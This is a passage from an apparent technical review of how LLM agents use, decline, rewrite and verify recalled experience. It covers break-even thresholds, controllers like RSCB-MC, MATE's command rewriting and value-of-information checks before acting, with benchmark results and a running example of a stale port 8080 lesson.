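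The ScienceWorld result comes from a very small memory, which held four workflows and six contrast links at the end of the run. More importantly, the list has no entry for living and non-living, so the links don't obviously cover the case that Zhu and colleagues use to motivate them. They also tested three trap tasks. The right warning reached the prompt each time, but they note that success still depends on the model following it.

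Following a link takes little compute because it needs no model call. The full system averaged 58.7 seconds per task, compared with 52.4 without memory, and used about twice as many input tokens.

### Whether telling the agent to check is enough

A much simpler option is to add a sentence to the prompt. *MemGuard* (2026) introduces its recalled records with the instruction "Before using a memory, check whether its condition holds." It also tells the agent not to follow a record that the current observation contradicts. In June, however, nothing the agent has observed contradicts the port 8080 lesson. For warnings from past failures, the wording is stricter, and the agent must avoid the risky action unless current evidence resolves the risk. This stricter rule is the better default for any record when the action can't be undone.

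*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent instructed to assess its past lessons against the current task and observations. With experience from household tasks, the agent reached 78.9% average progress on ScienceWorld, compared with 48.8% for the same model without memory. But the paper's main ablations removed other parts of the system, so the effect of the instruction is unknown.

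Xu and colleagues have more direct evidence from their tests of out-of-date experience with a calendar, task list and mail client. They told agents to check the documentation before changing anything. When the documentation was complete, the result depended on where the instruction was:

| Instruction to check the documentation | Success with out-of-date experience |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| In the system prompt | 29% |
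| In the message with the final task | 99% |

When the system prompt told agents to search the documentation, they did so 98% of the time in the earlier task but only 4% of the time in the final one, where the service had changed. They may have treated the earlier search as sufficient. When the instruction came with the final task instead, every agent searched.

An instruction to check can't help if the answer isn't available. When the documentation left out the deciding fact, every agent still searched, but the success rate was 25%, compared with 23% without the instruction. When the experience was still valid, checking raised the average number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and increased input tokens by 40%.

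### What the checks miss

In June, before anyone has looked up the process on port 8080, the four kinds of check would treat the record differently:

| Check | Likely result | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Program matches conditions | Rejects the record, because no stored fact identifies a test server | The stored facts are themselves out of date |
| Model judges conditions | Uncertain: the model may ask for more information or assume that the process is harmless | The model makes the same wrong assumption when judging as when acting |
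| Fall back to the plan without experience | Keeps the original plan | The original plan is also to kill the process |
| Contrast link | Gives no warning, because "kill" has no opposite on the list | The memory holds no opposing lesson |

None of them can test a condition that nobody wrote down. In *COUNTERMEM*, removing the condition field nearly tripled the rate of harmful uses on look-alike tasks.

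A model that acts on a wrong assumption may also approve that assumption when asked to judge it. In DiscernMem, the same 4-billion-parameter model acts, judges relevance and decides afterwards whether a record was within its scope. Clear evidence doesn't always correct the mistake. Xu and colleagues also told agents to read back what the service had stored and fix any mismatch. Success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, however, the agent received data showing the wrong state and made no further change.

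## Deciding when to leave recalled experience out of the prompt

Many records have no written conditions for when they apply, and an agent can't always check the conditions that others have. But the agent can estimate how likely a record is to help and leave it out of the prompt if that likelihood is low. It still attempts the task, but without that advice.

### The break-even point

*Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) assigns fixed scores to the outcomes of inserting a record or leaving it out. Inserting a record adds 2 points if it leads to a verified fix and subtracts 4 if it does harm. Leaving a record out adds 0.5 if it would have been wrong and nothing if it would have been good. The calculation below omits the smaller terms for user acceptance, rejection, delay and tokens.

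If the record is right with probability $p$, the expected scores are

$$\text{insert: } 2p - 4(1-p), \qquad \text{leave out: } 0.5(1-p)$$

The two are equal when $6.5p = 4.5$, so insertion pays only if $p$ is above about 0.69. A record with a 60% chance of being right should stay out. With a gain $g$ for a good insertion, a loss $h$ for a harmful one and a reward $r$ for a correct refusal, the break-even point is

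$$p^* = \frac{h + r}{g + h + r}$$

The designer sets the weights by judgment, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If bad advice only wastes a minute in a sandbox, $h$ might be 1, and the threshold falls to 0.43. If it could take down live payments, $h$ might be 100, and the threshold rises to 0.98. A single threshold for the whole memory is therefore hard to defend when some records are about reading files and others are about killing processes.

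The agent also needs a value for $p$. To get one from a similarity score, a developer has to check how often records with that score helped, because a score of 0.69 doesn't mean a 69% chance of being right. Another way is to use the record's own history. If it has helped in $k$ of $n$ uses, a common estimate is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which avoids treating a short history as certain. One success in one use gives 0.67, just too low to insert the record at Iscan's weights, and two in two gives 0.75.

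Estimating a record's usefulness from its past successes works badly when the record is stale. Suppose the port 8080 fix worked ten times out of ten between March and May. Its estimate is then 0.92, so the agent inserts it in June, even though all ten successes came before the payment system moved to that port.

### A controller that can decline

Iscan's system, RSCB-MC, is for coding agents that encounter errors with the same log but different causes. For example, Python raises `ModuleNotFoundError` both when the agent has activated the wrong virtual environment and when the list of folders Python searches is wrong. A fix for one problem doesn't solve the other.

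For each new error, the controller computes 16 features. Five describe the retrieval scores, such as the best score and its lead over the next one. Five measure how well the kind of failure, the named entities, the commands, the file paths and the stack trace match. Three cover past acceptances, rejections and harmful uses, and three cover delay and tokens. The controller then picks one of seven actions:

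- continue without memory
- explicitly decline to use a record
- ask for feedback
- insert the best fix
- insert a summary of the top three
- use only very specific evidence
- search more broadly

In its simplest form, the score of action $a$ given features $z$ is

$$S(a, z) = \hat{R}(a, z) - \mu\, \hat{p}_{\text{harm}}(a, z) - \lambda\, \hat{c}(a, z)$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the expected reward, $\hat{p}_{\text{harm}}$ the estimated chance of a harmful insertion and $\hat{c}$ the cost. The weights $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set how much risk and cost count. The controller takes the action with the highest score, but a separate safety rule can still replace an insertion with a refusal.

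Iscan replayed 40 stored events with each of two random seeds. The figures are percentages of events.

| Policy | Success | Harmful insertions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always insert the best match | 50.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| Same retriever with a simple refusal rule | 35.0 | 2.5 | 75.0 |
| RSCB-MC | 62.5 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Perfect knowledge of the labels | 67.5 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Without its options to refuse, RSCB-MC made harmful insertions in 17.5% of events, the same rate as the retriever that always inserts. The test was a small replay with no live agent. Stored labels determined whether each choice counted as a success, and a safe refusal counted as one. RSCB-MC and the always-insert retriever both produced a verified fix in 25% of events, so RSCB-MC's higher success rate came from other outcomes, including refusals. A simpler learning rule with a penalty for risk had a success rate of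 60.0%, two events fewer than RSCB-MC out of 80. The replay supports having an option to refuse, but it gives little evidence on whether all 16 features are worth computing.

### Similarity cut-offs and a model's choice

The simplest way to decide when to leave out recalled experience is to set a minimum similarity score. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such cut-offs with a language model's judgment in *Hippo*, a memory system that learns lessons by comparing several attempts at the same task. For a new task, Hippo retrieves the five most similar lessons, and a language model selects the ones that apply, if any.

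The test used 752 queries recorded on WebArena. A lesson counted as a match if it came from a task built on the same template. The memory held a match for 363 queries and none for the other 389.

| Method | Selects a match when one exists (%) | Refuses when none exists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar lesson, no cut-off | 59.8 | 0.0 |
| Cut-off at similarity 0.65 | 33.3 | 72.2 |
| Cut-off at similarity 0.75 | 7.4 | 99.5 |
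| Top five, then a model chooses | 75.2 | 62.0 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.65 to 0.75 nearly eliminates wrong insertions, but the agent then uses almost none of its memory. Compared with the 0.65 cut-off, letting the model choose works much better on useful lessons but is somewhat worse at refusing wrong ones, and it requires an extra model call.

Most of the missed matches were retrieval failures. The top five contained a match for 300 of the 363 queries, and the model selected it in 273 of those. A short list also helped the model, which found a match only 47.8% of the time when it had to choose from the whole memory.

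These figures can't be used directly in the break-even formula. Hippo made 273 correct selections but also inserted something for about 148 queries that had no match available, so at most 65% of its insertions were matches. That is below Iscan's threshold of 0.69, which means Hippo would do more harm than good if every other insertion did harm. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system raised success on WebArena from 64.2% to 72.9%, so lessons from other templates must often be harmless or even useful. It is unknown how much of the gain depends on selection, because Song and colleagues didn't rerun the agent with the alternative selection methods.

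### Learning from runs with and without memory

Whether the record changes the result is a better label than "same template". A system can get that label by running the same agent on the same task with and without the record, as in the paired test, and then learn to predict the difference.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mem-π*, train a separate 7-billion-parameter model that writes a short hint for each task or stays silent. It learns from past hints and then generates its own instead of retrieving a stored one. In the second stage of training, the agent attempts each task four times, once with no hint and three times with different hints. The learning signal for the decision is

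$$\Delta = V_{\text{silent}} - V_{\text{hint}}$$

where $V_{\text{silent}}$ is the reward of the run without a hint and $V_{\text{hint}}$ the average reward of the other three. A success earns 1, and a typical hint costs about 0.05 for its length. Suppose two of the three hints lead to success, so $V_{\text{hint}}$ is about 0.62. If the agent also succeeds without a hint, $\Delta$ is 0.38 and training favors silence. If it fails without one, $\Delta$ is −0.62 and training favors writing. When all four runs succeed, the small cost of length still tips the balance toward silence.

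With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, success on WebArena was 27.1% without memory, 31.4% with retrieved hints and 43.1% with Mem-π. Wang and colleagues also compared which tasks each method solved in one set of 165 test tasks. With retrieved hints, the agent solved 18 tasks that it failed without memory, but failed 13 that it solved without memory. With Mem-π, it gained 27 tasks and lost 7.

In one task, the agent had to find the best storage option for 40 game cards. The retrieved hint was to search for a "game card case", which excluded better products, and the agent failed. Mem-π gave no hint, and the agent succeeded. But Mem-π also wrote some bad hints. When a user asked how much they had spent on food in late January, its hint was to open every order and add up the totals. The agent failed, though it had solved the task by a shorter route without a hint.

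Mem-π gave no hints on about 71% of the easiest WebArena tasks and 13% of the hardest. The reported gains were largest on the hardest tasks, at 9.7 points, and smallest on the easiest, at 1.3. These figures are puzzling because the overall gain, reported as 16 points, can't be larger than the gain in every group. How much withholding hints contributes is also unclear, because the second stage of training improved the hints too. Training takes a lot of compute, at 6,400 agent runs (200 steps of eight tasks, with four attempts at each task).

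Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UPLIFTMEM*, keep stored records but value them as a set. Two records can complement each other, repeat each other or conflict, so separate scores can mislead. They define the uplift of a set $S$ on task $c$ as

$$\Delta(c, S) = V(c, S) - V(c, \emptyset)$$

where $V$ is the expected result with that set in the prompt and $\emptyset$ is the empty set. Success accounts for most of $V$, with a bonus for using fewer steps. A small model learns to predict uplift from pairs of runs. For a new task, the program starts with 50 similar records and builds up sets by adding one record at a time. It returns the set with the highest predicted uplift, or no records if none has a positive value.

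They tested this on MemSyco-Bench, which measures whether a model relies on memory only when it should. They kept the five memory stores fixed and changed only the retrieval method. On the questions about when to use memory, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 66.5%, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 68.8%. Scoring records separately gave 57.5% and 60.0%, so most of the gain came from learning uplift, and scoring records as sets added about 9 points.

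The learned values don't always carry over to new kinds of question. When Liang and colleagues trained without the questions about whether a memory is within its proper scope, accuracy on those questions was 20.3 points lower than with full training. A developer who adds a new type of task should expect to collect new paired runs for it.

### Deciding again at every step

The methods so far make this decision before the agent starts, when it is hardest to know what the agent will need. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a second model, the Proactive Memory Agent, which runs alongside the acting model and decides during the task. At each step, it reads the last eight messages, updates its notes on the current task, and either inserts a short reminder for the next action or adds nothing.

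In one customer-service task, a user claimed Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. Without reminders, the acting agent paid compensation based on the claim. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the acting agent to rely on the verified record.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer-service tasks. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting model, it gained only 2.4 points on the command-line tasks and 2.5 on the customer-service tasks.

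The evidence that letting the memory agent stay silent helps is weak. In a separate comparison on the customer-service tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% when the memory agent could stay silent and 61.5% when it had to write a reminder at every step. Allowing silence gave better results on the airline tasks, 78% against 72%, but that is a difference of three tasks out of 50. Showing the acting agent all the notes at every step gave 58.6%, so selecting what to mention mattered more than allowing silence.

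The quality of the memory agent matters too. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model in that role lowered the acting agent's average reward on another set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the memory model raised the reward to 0.734. All these reminders came from the current task, so the tests don't show whether a memory agent would recognize outdated advice from an earlier one. The memory agent also needs extra model calls at every step.

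### Stronger executors need a stricter rule

Whether a record helps also depends on how well the executor would do without it. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested this on 99 real bug-fixing tasks with a memory of 300 solved ones. They condensed each old trajectory into a document of about 270 tokens that describes where the bug was, its cause, the agent's fix and how the agent checked it. The program always inserts one document at the start. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In the last column, the benchmark's own labels determined which document was the right one.

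| Model | No memory | Retrieved document | Labeled document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that memory helps agents of middling ability but hurts the strongest ones. The table shows an upper limit to that range but no lower one, since the weakest model gained about as much as any. They suggest that a strong model would have found the bug anyway, and that the document displaces the model's own reasoning.

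Each figure comes from a single run, so chance is a serious concern. Sonnet 4.5 without memory solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks in three runs, and its gain over those three runs was only 2.0 points. Only the drop for Opus 4.8, from 47 tasks to 39, is clearly larger than that variation.

A small extension of the break-even calculation shows why ability should matter. Let $b$ be the executor's success rate with no record, $s_1$ its rate with a right record and $s_0$ its rate with a wrong one. Counting only success, insertion pays if

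$$p > \frac{b - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Suppose an executor succeeds 90% of the time with a right record and 20% with a wrong one. If it succeeds 30% of the time without a record, a record is worth using when it has more than a 14% chance of being right. If the executor succeeds 80% of the time alone, that chance must exceed 86%. A threshold tuned on last year's model can therefore be far too low for its replacement. If even the right record lowers success, so that $s_1$ is below $b$, no threshold helps. That may be the case for Opus 4.8, which did worse even with the labeled documents, although two of the 99 tasks had no labeled documents.

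Recalled experience can also help strong models. On the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 81.5% to 88.5%, nearly as large a gain as the 8.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are averages over three full runs with eight attempts per task, so they are much more reliable than REM's. Hippo's model can reject every lesson, while REM always inserts a document. Hippo's lessons also come from comparing several attempts. Either difference could explain why the strongest model still gained, but no experiment has tested them separately.

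Chen and colleagues recommend a short trial without memory for each new model. They also tried withholding part of the experience, the detailed edits from the old task, until the agent's work first fails a test or check, not counting tests it wrote itself. The program then removes the edits after one step. Over three runs with Sonnet 4.5, this solved 27.6% of tasks, compared with 25.3% when the agent got the edits as soon as it changed any source code and 26.9% when it never got them. These differences could be due to chance, but waiting used about 12% fewer cost-weighted tokens than inserting the edits early. Waiting suits tasks where a first failure does little harm, unlike the port example, where the first failure may be a payment outage.

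### Useful records that stay out

A system can avoid all harmful insertions by never inserting anything. In a separate test with 56 cases, RSCB-MC refused every time. This was right in 57.1% of cases and wrong in the other 42.9%, where a stored record would have helped. Iscan's simpler retriever also refused too often when queries were reworded. On 96 reworded queries, it ranked the right record first 80.2% of the time when it had to return something, but only 51.0% when it could refuse. Both versions scored 100% with the original wording, so a developer who tuned the refusal rule on that wording wouldn't have noticed the loss.

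Wrongly leaving out a useful record is also hard to detect in use. Inserting a harmful record may cause a visible failure, but if the agent underestimates a record's value and leaves it out, it gets no new evidence to correct the estimate.

Liang and colleagues deal with this through extra training runs, called probes, on sets of records that the retriever would otherwise pass over. They choose a probe by how likely its result is to change a decision. If the retriever currently prefers one set to another by a predicted margin $\mu$, and a probe could shift that margin by a typical amount $s$, the expected value of the probe is

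$$E = s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right) - \mu\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With $s = 0.2$, a probe is worth 0.080 if the two sets are tied and only 0.006 if one leads by 0.3. One of the two sets can be the empty one, so a probe can also test whether a rejected record deserves another chance.

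Choosing probes this way gave 66.5% accuracy on the MemSyco-Bench questions with Qwen3-4B, compared with 55.9% for random probes with the same maximum number allowed. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 68.8% and 54.9%. Probing only works for tasks that the program can safely run more than once. A developer could test the port 8080 fix this way on a copy of the server, but not on the machine that handles payments.

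## Rewriting recalled experience to fit the current task

Leaving a record out of the prompt is wasteful if its advice is still good and only its wording is out of date. Suppose a new version of the deployment tool in the port 8080 example replaces the command `deploy web --retry` with `deploy retry web` in April. The March record still describes the right procedure for a leftover test server, but an agent that copies the old command gets an error. Plain retrieval skips the step of updating the command while keeping the advice, which is known as the "revise" step in case-based reasoning.

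The 2026 survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this problem schema drift. It recommends tracking tool versions in stored records and checking the records against the current interface, and notes that few systems do either.

### How MATE rewrites a trajectory

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, describe MATE, a program that rewrites retrieved trajectories before they enter the prompt. It works without any extra model calls:

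1. Remove old instructions. A stored trajectory may begin with the instructions from the earlier run, which can contradict the current ones.
2. Extract the steps. For each action, the program keeps the message before it as the condition and the message after it as the effect, cutting each to 320 characters. It drops the model's written reasoning.
3. Translate the actions. The program looks up each action in a fixed set of rules and replaces old wording with new.
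4. Choose a layout. For household tasks, the result is a list of conditions, actions and effects. For trip planning, it is a list of constraints, filled in with the dates and budget of the current request.
5. Fit the token limit. The program adds whole trajectories in order of similarity while there is room. If even the first is too long, it keeps only the beginning.

The third step turns a stored action $a$ into

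$$\hat{a} = \begin{cases} \mu(a) & \text{if a rule matches } a \text{ exactly} \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the current wording. The program leaves an action alone if no rule covers it, so it never guesses what an unfamiliar command means.

Li and colleagues don't list their rules, but one of them probably covers the command for placing objects. Older ALFWorld agents wrote "put candle 1 in/on drawer 1". The newer form, based on the command list in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026), is "move candle 1 to drawer 1".

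### Finding the cause of the harm

The main test used 134 ALFWorld tasks. For each task, the program retrieved the ten most similar of 252 successful trajectories, all recorded with the older commands. Every prompt, with or without retrieved trajectories, contained one example written by a person. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

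| Retrieved records in the prompt | Average tokens | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Raw trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Raw trajectories, cut to the token limit | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full trajectories with corrected commands | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| Corrected trajectories, packed under the limit | about 1,500 | 70.9 | 83.6 |
| List of corrected actions only | 290 | 79.1 | 91.8 |
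| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| MATE without correcting commands | 1,619 | 51.5 | not tested |

Raw trajectories severely hurt the smaller model's performance, even though every one of them had succeeded. Correcting the commands, which changed only 19 of 877 lines, recovered 62 points. Cutting the trajectories to about 2,000 tokens recovered only 3, so length was not the main cause. The size of the effect makes sense if the outdated command was the one for placing objects, because five of the six kinds of ALFWorld task end with placing something, and an agent that kept copying the old command could hardly finish any of those.

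Length mattered more for the larger model. Shortening the raw trajectories recovered 11 points, while correcting the full-length ones brought the model only to 88.1%, barely above its result with no records.

MATE's gain over having no records is 9.0 points for the 14B model ($p = 0.065$) and 6.0 for the 72B model ($p = 0.021$), and only the second is statistically significant. Both gains are much smaller than those over raw trajectories, so MATE mainly prevents the drop in performance that raw trajectories cause.

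The condition and effect fields didn't measurably improve accuracy. A bare list of corrected actions did nearly as well with less than a fifth of the tokens. With the 14B model, the agent solved 15 tasks with MATE that it failed with the bare list, and 12 with the bare list that it failed with MATE. Removing the token limit didn't change MATE's accuracy, but it raised the average length to 7,861 tokens.

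The limit does make a compact format useful. Under the same limit, MATE beat corrected full trajectories at both model sizes, probably because fewer full trajectories fit within it.

GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model from another company, had the same problem. Its success rate fell from 78.4% to 59.7% when it was given raw trajectories. It failed 38 tasks that it had solved without them and solved 13 that it had failed.

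The trajectories came from an earlier project, *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), where the same kinds of record had helped. On ALFWorld, trajectories raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 41.3% to 69.6%, and trajectories plus a written summary raised it to 77.2%. When Li and colleagues tested the same model with trajectories plus a summary under the new commands, it solved 62.7% of tasks, well below the 87.3% it solved with neither. The two tests aren't directly comparable because the model's starting scores differ so much. But summaries alone still worked under the new commands, with the 14B model solving 74.6% of tasks and the 72B model solving 90.3%. A summary probably contains fewer exact commands to copy.

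### Where these rules stop helping

Rewriting did not help when the records were already in the current format. With fresh ALFWorld records, the 14B model solved 79.9% of tasks using raw trajectories and 76.9% using MATE. On ScienceWorld, the figures were 38.3% and 36.9%, compared with 25.5% without records.

Rewriting can also remove information the agent needs. In TravelPlanner, the agent must produce a complete trip plan that meets every stated requirement. With the 72B model, 11.3% of plans passed when both the planner and the executor received full trajectories, 6.4% passed with MATE, and 0.3% passed without retrieved records. MATE gives the model a list of constraints that covers transport, lodging, meals, attractions and total cost, but a full trajectory also shows how an earlier plan fitted them together.

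MATE can't repair a false precondition. Its "condition" is the message that came before the action, and that message may leave out the fact the action depended on. The program also leaves it to the executor to compare the message with the current state.

Some outdated records need no rewriting because the change is visible in the new task. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B an old shopping procedure for almonds and rice crackers: search for each product, find the cheapest one and add up the prices. The new tasks changed the quantities, replaced search results with a table, or offered a discount on a more expensive pair. In one task, the two cheapest items cost \$8 together, while another pair cost \$7 after the discount. The model chose the \$7 pair every time.

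In 32 runs, a quarter of them without memory, the model never made the mistake that the old procedure would have caused. An earlier pilot had one suspicious failure, in which the model chose a \$36.80 basket with memory and a \$20.00 one without it, but follow-up tests showed no recurring pattern. These tests were easy because the prompt contained every fact the model needed, and because the model only had to give an answer, so no outdated command could fail.

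### Letting a model do the rewriting

Exact rules cover only the changes that somebody has listed, but a language model can adapt a record more freely. After a successful task, the system in *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) removes names, numbers and long reasoning from the log to leave a general plan, which it files under a keyword such as "mean calculation". When a new task has the same keyword, a small model fills in the plan with the new details. Otherwise, a large model makes a new plan.

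On FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, the system answered 85.5% correctly with adapted plans and 72.0% when the small model received full logs. The adapted plans were slightly cheaper, at \$1.86 against \$1.99 for the whole test. Across all the benchmarks, the system cost about half as much as always planning with the large model and was about 97% as accurate.

The comparison with full logs doesn't isolate the benefit of adaptation, because the plans were also much shorter and the small model struggled with long logs. The tests also didn't change any tool's interface between storing a plan and reusing it. A model might handle a renamed command that no rule covers, but it might also drop a condition or invent an argument. Writing fresh guidance from stored episodes, as Anti-Persistence does, carries the same risk. A program should therefore check every rewritten command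 against the tool's current interface before the agent runs it.

### Training the executor to use retrieved trajectories

Another option is to leave the records unchanged and train the model that reads them. Ferraz and colleagues did this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each training prompt contained the two most similar trajectories from other runs, and the model learned to produce a scripted expert's actions.

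They trained on three kinds of ALFWorld task, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. They then tested on 61 tasks of three new kinds: heating an object, cooling one, and moving two. This training did not cover the new kinds of task, but the agent could retrieve expert trajectories for them during the tests. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved.

| Model | No training, with retrieval | Ordinary training, no retrieval | Ordinary training, retrieval in the test only | Training and test both with retrieval |
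|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

The fairest baseline for training with retrieval is ordinary training with retrieval added only at test time, because the agent has the same records available in both cases. Training with retrieval beat this baseline by 20 to 70 points on ALFWorld. The gains were smaller on ScienceWorld, where Ministral rose from 28.1% to 42.2% and Qwen2.5-7B-1M from 12.5% to 29.7%. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B could be chance, and Gemma didn't improve.

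It's unclear whether this training reduces copying. Ferraz and colleagues didn't measure how closely the agents' actions matched the recalled ones, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In one experiment, Ministral tried the new ALFWorld tasks without memory and failed all of them. On a second attempt, it could retrieve only those failed trajectories, which contained no complete solution to copy. The version trained with retrieval then solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 30.6% when it had no records. The version with ordinary training solved 31.1% either way. So training with retrieval taught the model to use information from failed attempts. But the rooms hadn't changed between attempts, so a failed trajectory could still show where an object was.

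On ScienceWorld, failed attempts misled the trained model. It solved 47.9% of tasks with the expert records alone and 29.7% when memory also included its own failed attempts. The success rate of the version with ordinary training fell less, from 31.2% to 21.9%.

The training also made the models depend on having suitable records. With an empty memory, Ministral solved 3.1% of the new ScienceWorld tasks after training with retrieval, compared with 14.6% after ordinary training. The trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.2% of the new ALFWorld tasks with matching records, but 50.8% when the memory held records from the other kinds of task. The untrained model solved 54.1% with the same unsuitable records.

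None of these tests changed the commands or the rules of the environment after the agent stored its records. They show that a model can learn to make better use of relevant trajectories, but not that it can learn to spot stale ones. This approach also requires a model that the developer can train.

### When to rewrite and when to discard

These results suggest checking a recalled record in the following order:

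1. Check its preconditions. If one is false, discard the record for this task. If one is unknown, the agent must find out before it acts.
2. Compare its commands with the tool's current interface. If they still work and the details match, insert the record unchanged.
3. If only the wording of a command has changed, translate it with an exact rule. Keep the original trajectory in the store, in case the rule turns out to be wrong.
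4. If names, dates or quantities differ, let a model fill in the current ones, then check the finished commands with a program.
5. If an essential step has no current equivalent, leave out the commands. A short summary of the goal and the general approach may still help.

Preconditions should be checked before a record is translated, because a successful translation can make a bad record more dangerous. Suppose the March record contains an old form of the kill command that the server no longer accepts in June, when the payment system is using port 8080. An agent that copies the command gets an error, and the payment system keeps running. If a program translates the command before anyone checks which process is using the port, the command works and payments stop.

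## Checking the world before acting on a memory

An agent often can't tell from its prompt whether a precondition still holds. It can find out by running a read-only command or asking the user, but every check takes time, costs money or tries the user's patience. The agent therefore needs a way to decide which remembered facts to check, when to act without checking, and when not to act at all.

### One address, two shipments

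*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a remembered shipping address. The user supplied it sixty days ago, nothing has contradicted it since, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address would be more trouble than a mistake, so it should send them without checking. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to send the item if it can't. The stored record is identical in both cases, so a score computed from the record alone can't determine whether the agent should check.

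They use "premises" to mean the facts that must hold for a proposed action, with its actual arguments, to be possible, aimed at the right target, and permitted. A memory supports an action if the agent relies on it for one of these premises, and it is critical if an error in it would make the outcome much worse. The address supports both shipments but is critical only for the valuable one. Checks are most useful for critical memories.

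### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a premise is false, and a probe gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the premise is true or false. The probe confirms the premise with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the premise is false is then

$$p^+ = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.66} \approx 0.045 \quad \text{after a confirmation,} \qquad p^- = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.34} \approx 0.79 \quad \text{after a refutation.}$$

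If the agent will act whatever the probe shows, its overall chance of acting on a false premise is $0.66 \times 0.045 + 0.34 \times 0.79 = 0.3$, the same as before the probe, so the probe is wasted effort. A check has value only if some answer would change what the agent does, a principle that Wang and colleagues take from Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

Now let declining to act cost 1, the probe cost 0.1, and acting on a false premise cost $\theta$. The agent has three options, with these expected costs:

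$$\text{act: } 0.3\,\theta, \qquad \text{decline: } 1, \qquad \text{probe, and act only if confirmed: } 0.1 + 0.34 + 0.03\,\theta$$

In the last expression, 0.34 is the chance of a refutation times the loss from declining, and $0.03\,\theta$ is the loss from errors the probe misses.

| Cost of an error ($\theta$) | Act | Probe | Decline | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1 | Act unchecked |
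| 10 | 3.00 | 0.74 | 1 | Probe |
| 30 | 9.00 | 1.34 | 1 | Decline without probing |

Checking is the best option only when $\theta$ is between about 1.6 and 18.7. Above that range, checking is not worthwhile despite the higher stakes, because even a confirmation leaves a 4.5% chance that the premise is false. At $\theta = 30$, acting after a confirmation would have an expected loss of about 1.36, which is worse than declining. No answer from this probe could then justify acting, so there is no reason to run it.

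A more accurate probe raises the upper limit on how bad an error can be before probing stops being the best choice. Looking up which process holds port 8080 is quick and nearly always right. If the lookup is right 99.9% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.01, probing is the best choice whenever the penalty for an error is between about 1.04 and 2,300 times the penalty for not deploying. A payment outage probably falls in that range, so the agent should look. If the outage would be worse than that, the agent needs a second source, such as a person who knows the server. With a perfect probe there is no upper limit, as long as the penalty for probing is below 0.7 in this example.

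*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a check of this kind that is already in use. Copilot's coding agents store each fact with references to the lines of code that support it, and they are prompted to read those lines before using the fact. The check takes a few read operations and added no significant delay. When GitHub planted false memories in its tests, the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories. In a trial with real developers, the developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without it. The trial didn't test memory without the check, so it doesn't show how much the check contributed.

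### A gate that chooses its own checks

AMV-Guard, the system that Wang and colleagues built on this reasoning, sits between the model that proposes an action and the program that runs it:

1. Let harmless actions through. Only actions that change something or have outside consequences go through the remaining steps.
2. List the premises. A language model proposes some, and a set of rules adds others from the tool's documented requirements. A filter then removes suggestions that were repeatedly irrelevant in training.
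3. Estimate how likely each remembered fact is to be wrong. A small statistical model does this from features such as the fact's age, its source and whether other records contradict it.
4. Estimate the loss if a premise is false. Messaging the wrong person, for example, has a different cost from a failed task.
5. Run the most valuable check, update the estimates with Bayes' rule, and repeat until no remaining check is worth its cost.
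6. Decide. The action runs if its expected loss and its chance of harm are both low enough. If a premise is almost certainly false, the agent gets the evidence and can propose another action. Otherwise the gate declines.

The value of check $q$ in the fifth step is

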